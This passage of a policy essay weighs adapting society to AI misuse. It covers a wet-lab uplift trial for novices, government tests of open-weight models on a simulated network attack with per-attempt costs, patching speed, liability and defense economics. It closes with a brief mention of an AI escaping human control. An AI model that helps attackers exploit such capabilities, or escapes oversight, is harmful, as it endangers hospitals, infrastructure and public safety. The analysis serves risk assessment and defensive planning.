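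The trial had too few successes to detect a moderate effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing the main tasks, a trial like this would have had only about a one-in-three chance of showing it. Hong and colleagues also supplied the materials and the laboratory, so the trial doesn't measure how hard those are to get. The tasks were separate, so nobody had to carry out a whole project.

The models' age is a more important limitation of the trial by December 2026, because the trial ran from June to August 2025. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' conversations and laboratory notes in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026). They found that the models had often given wrong advice, including serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and they expect a new trial could find a larger effect. Lack of practical skill therefore explains less of the original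 result than it first seemed to.

AI already helps novices much more with biology on a computer. Zhang reports in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. Five of Hong's novices finished the main tasks without any AI, which supports their warning.

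The remaining checks can make up for some of the help that AI gives. Suppose AI multiplies an attacker's chance of success in the laboratory by u, and a new check on materials independently stops a share k of attempts. The overall chance of success changes by a factor of

u(1 − k),

so the check cancels the effect of AI when k = 1 − 1/u. For the trial's estimate of 1.4, the check would have to stop 30 percent of attempts. At the top of the interval, 2.62, it would have to stop 62 percent, and for a fivefold effect 80 percent. This assumes that AI doesn't also help the attacker get past the check or encourage more people to try.

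In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a fivefold effect in a future trial would go with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. The smaller increase in risk makes sense if many of the obstacles to causing an outbreak lie outside the laboratory.

Checks on materials could also improve. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), Edward You, who worked on biosecurity at the FBI, recalls that the first American guidance on DNA orders had to address what people were ordering and why. He and the other advisers made lists of dangerous sequences but did much less to address why people were ordering them. He would now also consult people who understand logistics and relationships between sellers and customers.

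New trials would show when stronger checks become urgent. In an essay for METR (2026), one of the trial's researchers proposes running one about every six months. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, and four new leading models came out while it was running. The researcher accepts that companies will release some models before the results arrive, since they can tighten a closed model's safeguards later. Nobody can do that to a model whose weights are public or on someone's home computer, so trials of closed models are most useful if they finish before cheaper models become as capable.

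### Repairing software before attackers reach it

A cyberattack needs no laboratory or controlled materials, so a person with a capable model and an internet connection can begin at once. AISI tested models on a simulated attack against a company network of about 20 machines, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which came out less than seven months earlier. One attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which did not get as far. The simulated network had no staff or software actively defending it, so a well-protected company would be harder to attack.

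The strongest closed models may have a larger lead. In July 2026, British and American government testers assessed Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3, including its ability to turn a known flaw into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). In October, Moonshot said it had reduced the hacking ability of its next model, K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). Users may be able to restore some of that ability by fine-tuning.

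While defenders have a stronger model than attackers, they can use it to find flaws in software. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to a small group of organizations, including Apple, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, so they could check their own software. OpenAI gave a wider range of defenders access to a specialized model, with some getting more access than others.

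Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) warn in *Beyond Glasswing* that AI finds software flaws faster than people can fix them. Developers have to test each repair because a hasty one can break working systems, and then every organization that uses the software has to install the repair. Aspen Digital, a program of the Aspen Institute, reviewed the months after Mythos Preview appeared and found that new models had sped up discovery without speeding up repair.

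The speed of repair matters as much as the length of the head start. Suppose, for illustration, that a widely used program has 1,000 flaws that AI can find, and its developers fix 100 a month. A four-month head start would leave 600 flaws, and a seven-month head start would leave 300. If the developers could fix 200 a month, only 200 flaws would remain after four months and none after five. Paying for more people and better tools to repair software is also likely to be easier than persuading every open-weight developer in the world to wait.

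Hospitals, water companies and ports struggle most to keep up. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that many have old systems and small budgets, and survived partly because there were too few skilled attackers to bother with them. Cheap AI removes that protection. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide which organizations need help first, pay for tools they can actually use, and send engineers to install them. One American program is already spending more than $40 million on automatic repair tools for hospitals.

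Kapoor and Narayanan are more optimistic because security experts have dealt with a similar change before. For years, automated programs that anyone could download have been better than people at finding some kinds of flaws. Defenders gained more from these programs than attackers did, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. They acknowledge, however, that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites in the early years of the internet, before defenses improved. The comparison is more encouraging for large software companies than for a hospital that can't install updates quickly.

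### Punishment and liability

Bernardi and colleagues count punishment as a way of avoiding harm, since its main purpose is to discourage people from attempting it. Laws against hacking and biological weapons already apply to someone who breaks them using a home-trained model, and they don't require police to monitor anyone's computer beforehand.

Punishment deters people who expect to be caught and have something to lose. That may include an employee with a grudge or a student showing off. A criminal in a country that won't extradite suspects has little to fear from punishment, and someone willing to die in an attack has even less. Bernardi and colleagues note that small groups such as terrorists may also be more willing than governments to attack essential services, because they are harder to hold accountable and fear retaliation less.

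People who publish a dangerous model without meaning harm are a different problem. Kapoor and Narayanan recall a 1995 bill that would have banned all bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version Congress eventually passed applies only to people who knowingly help someone commit a crime. A similar law for AI would not affect most researchers, but it also would not cover a hobbyist who posted a model for everyone with no particular crime in mind.

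Civil liability, which makes people pay for damage they cause, gives such a hobbyist much less reason to be careful than it gives a wealthy company. Suppose a safety test would reduce the chance of a disaster by Δp, the disaster would cause damage D, and the developer owns W. If the developer cares only about money, the test is worth paying for when it costs less than

Δp × min(D, W),

because a court can't collect more than the developer owns. Let the test reduce the chance of a billion-dollar disaster by one in a thousand. A company worth many billions should be willing to pay up to $1 million for it, but a hobbyist with $50,000 should pay no more than $50. The chance that nobody ever traces the model lowers both figures.

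Drivers must carry insurance because few could pay for a serious accident themselves. If AI developers also had to carry it, insurers might refuse to cover untested models or charge more for them. But someone training a model at home could avoid buying insurance more easily than a driver, whose car is visible on the road and has a license plate. People who give software away also face less liability. The European Union's 2024 directive on product liability covers software but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business.

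Liability is more promising for companies that can reduce the damage, such as software makers that leave known flaws unrepaired or DNA suppliers that don't screen orders. These companies have assets and known addresses, and they remain in business after an attack. Too much liability could still drive out small suppliers or discourage volunteers who maintain free software. When no liable party can compensate victims, Bernardi and colleagues suggest schemes that spread the cost of cyberattacks more widely.

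### When an attack costs less than its defense

The main objection to relying on adaptation is that an attacker may spend very little while defenders spend billions. A thousand attempts at AISI's simulated attack would cost about $1,200 at the price AISI calculated for DeepSeek's model. A government has to protect every hospital because an attacker needs to find only one weak one. One pathogen could spread around the world and require vaccines for billions of people.

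A defense is worth buying if it costs less than the harm it prevents, even if the attack is cheap. Suppose a pandemic would cost the world $10 trillion, which is less than the International Monetary Fund's estimate for Covid-19's cost. Spending $10 billion a year on preparation would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 0.1 percentage points. Much of that preparation would also help against natural outbreaks, just as better network security helps against ordinary criminals.

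Defenders can also share their work. Once a developer has repaired a software flaw, copying the repair costs almost nothing, so one team can protect millions of computers. The same ease of copying makes model weights hard to contain. The advantage is smaller when each organization has to do its own testing or replace old equipment. It is also smaller for defenses against disease, because masks and vaccines have to be made for each person.

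These replies don't work for every attack. If one successful attack could kill hundreds of millions of people, compensation and repair would mean little, and a defense that usually worked might not be good enough. Toner admits that the interval could be too short, or the necessary changes too difficult, to prevent enormous damage. She is particularly pessimistic about several new threats arriving within a few years.

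Adaptation is a poor argument for abandoning every control on AI. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, recommends preparing while threats are still fairly limited, in addition to governing AI at its source. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a society's resilience determines how much risk it can safely absorb, and releasing a model's weights lowers the overall risk only if defenses improve faster than attackers gain access. A developer who applies this test has a good reason to wait before publishing a model if hospitals and power companies have not yet fixed the flaws it can exploit.

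Toner limits her argument to people misusing AI. Societies have long dealt with criminals and terrorists who use new tools, but they have no experience with machines more capable than people. She is much less confident that adapting over time would work against an AI that escaped human control.
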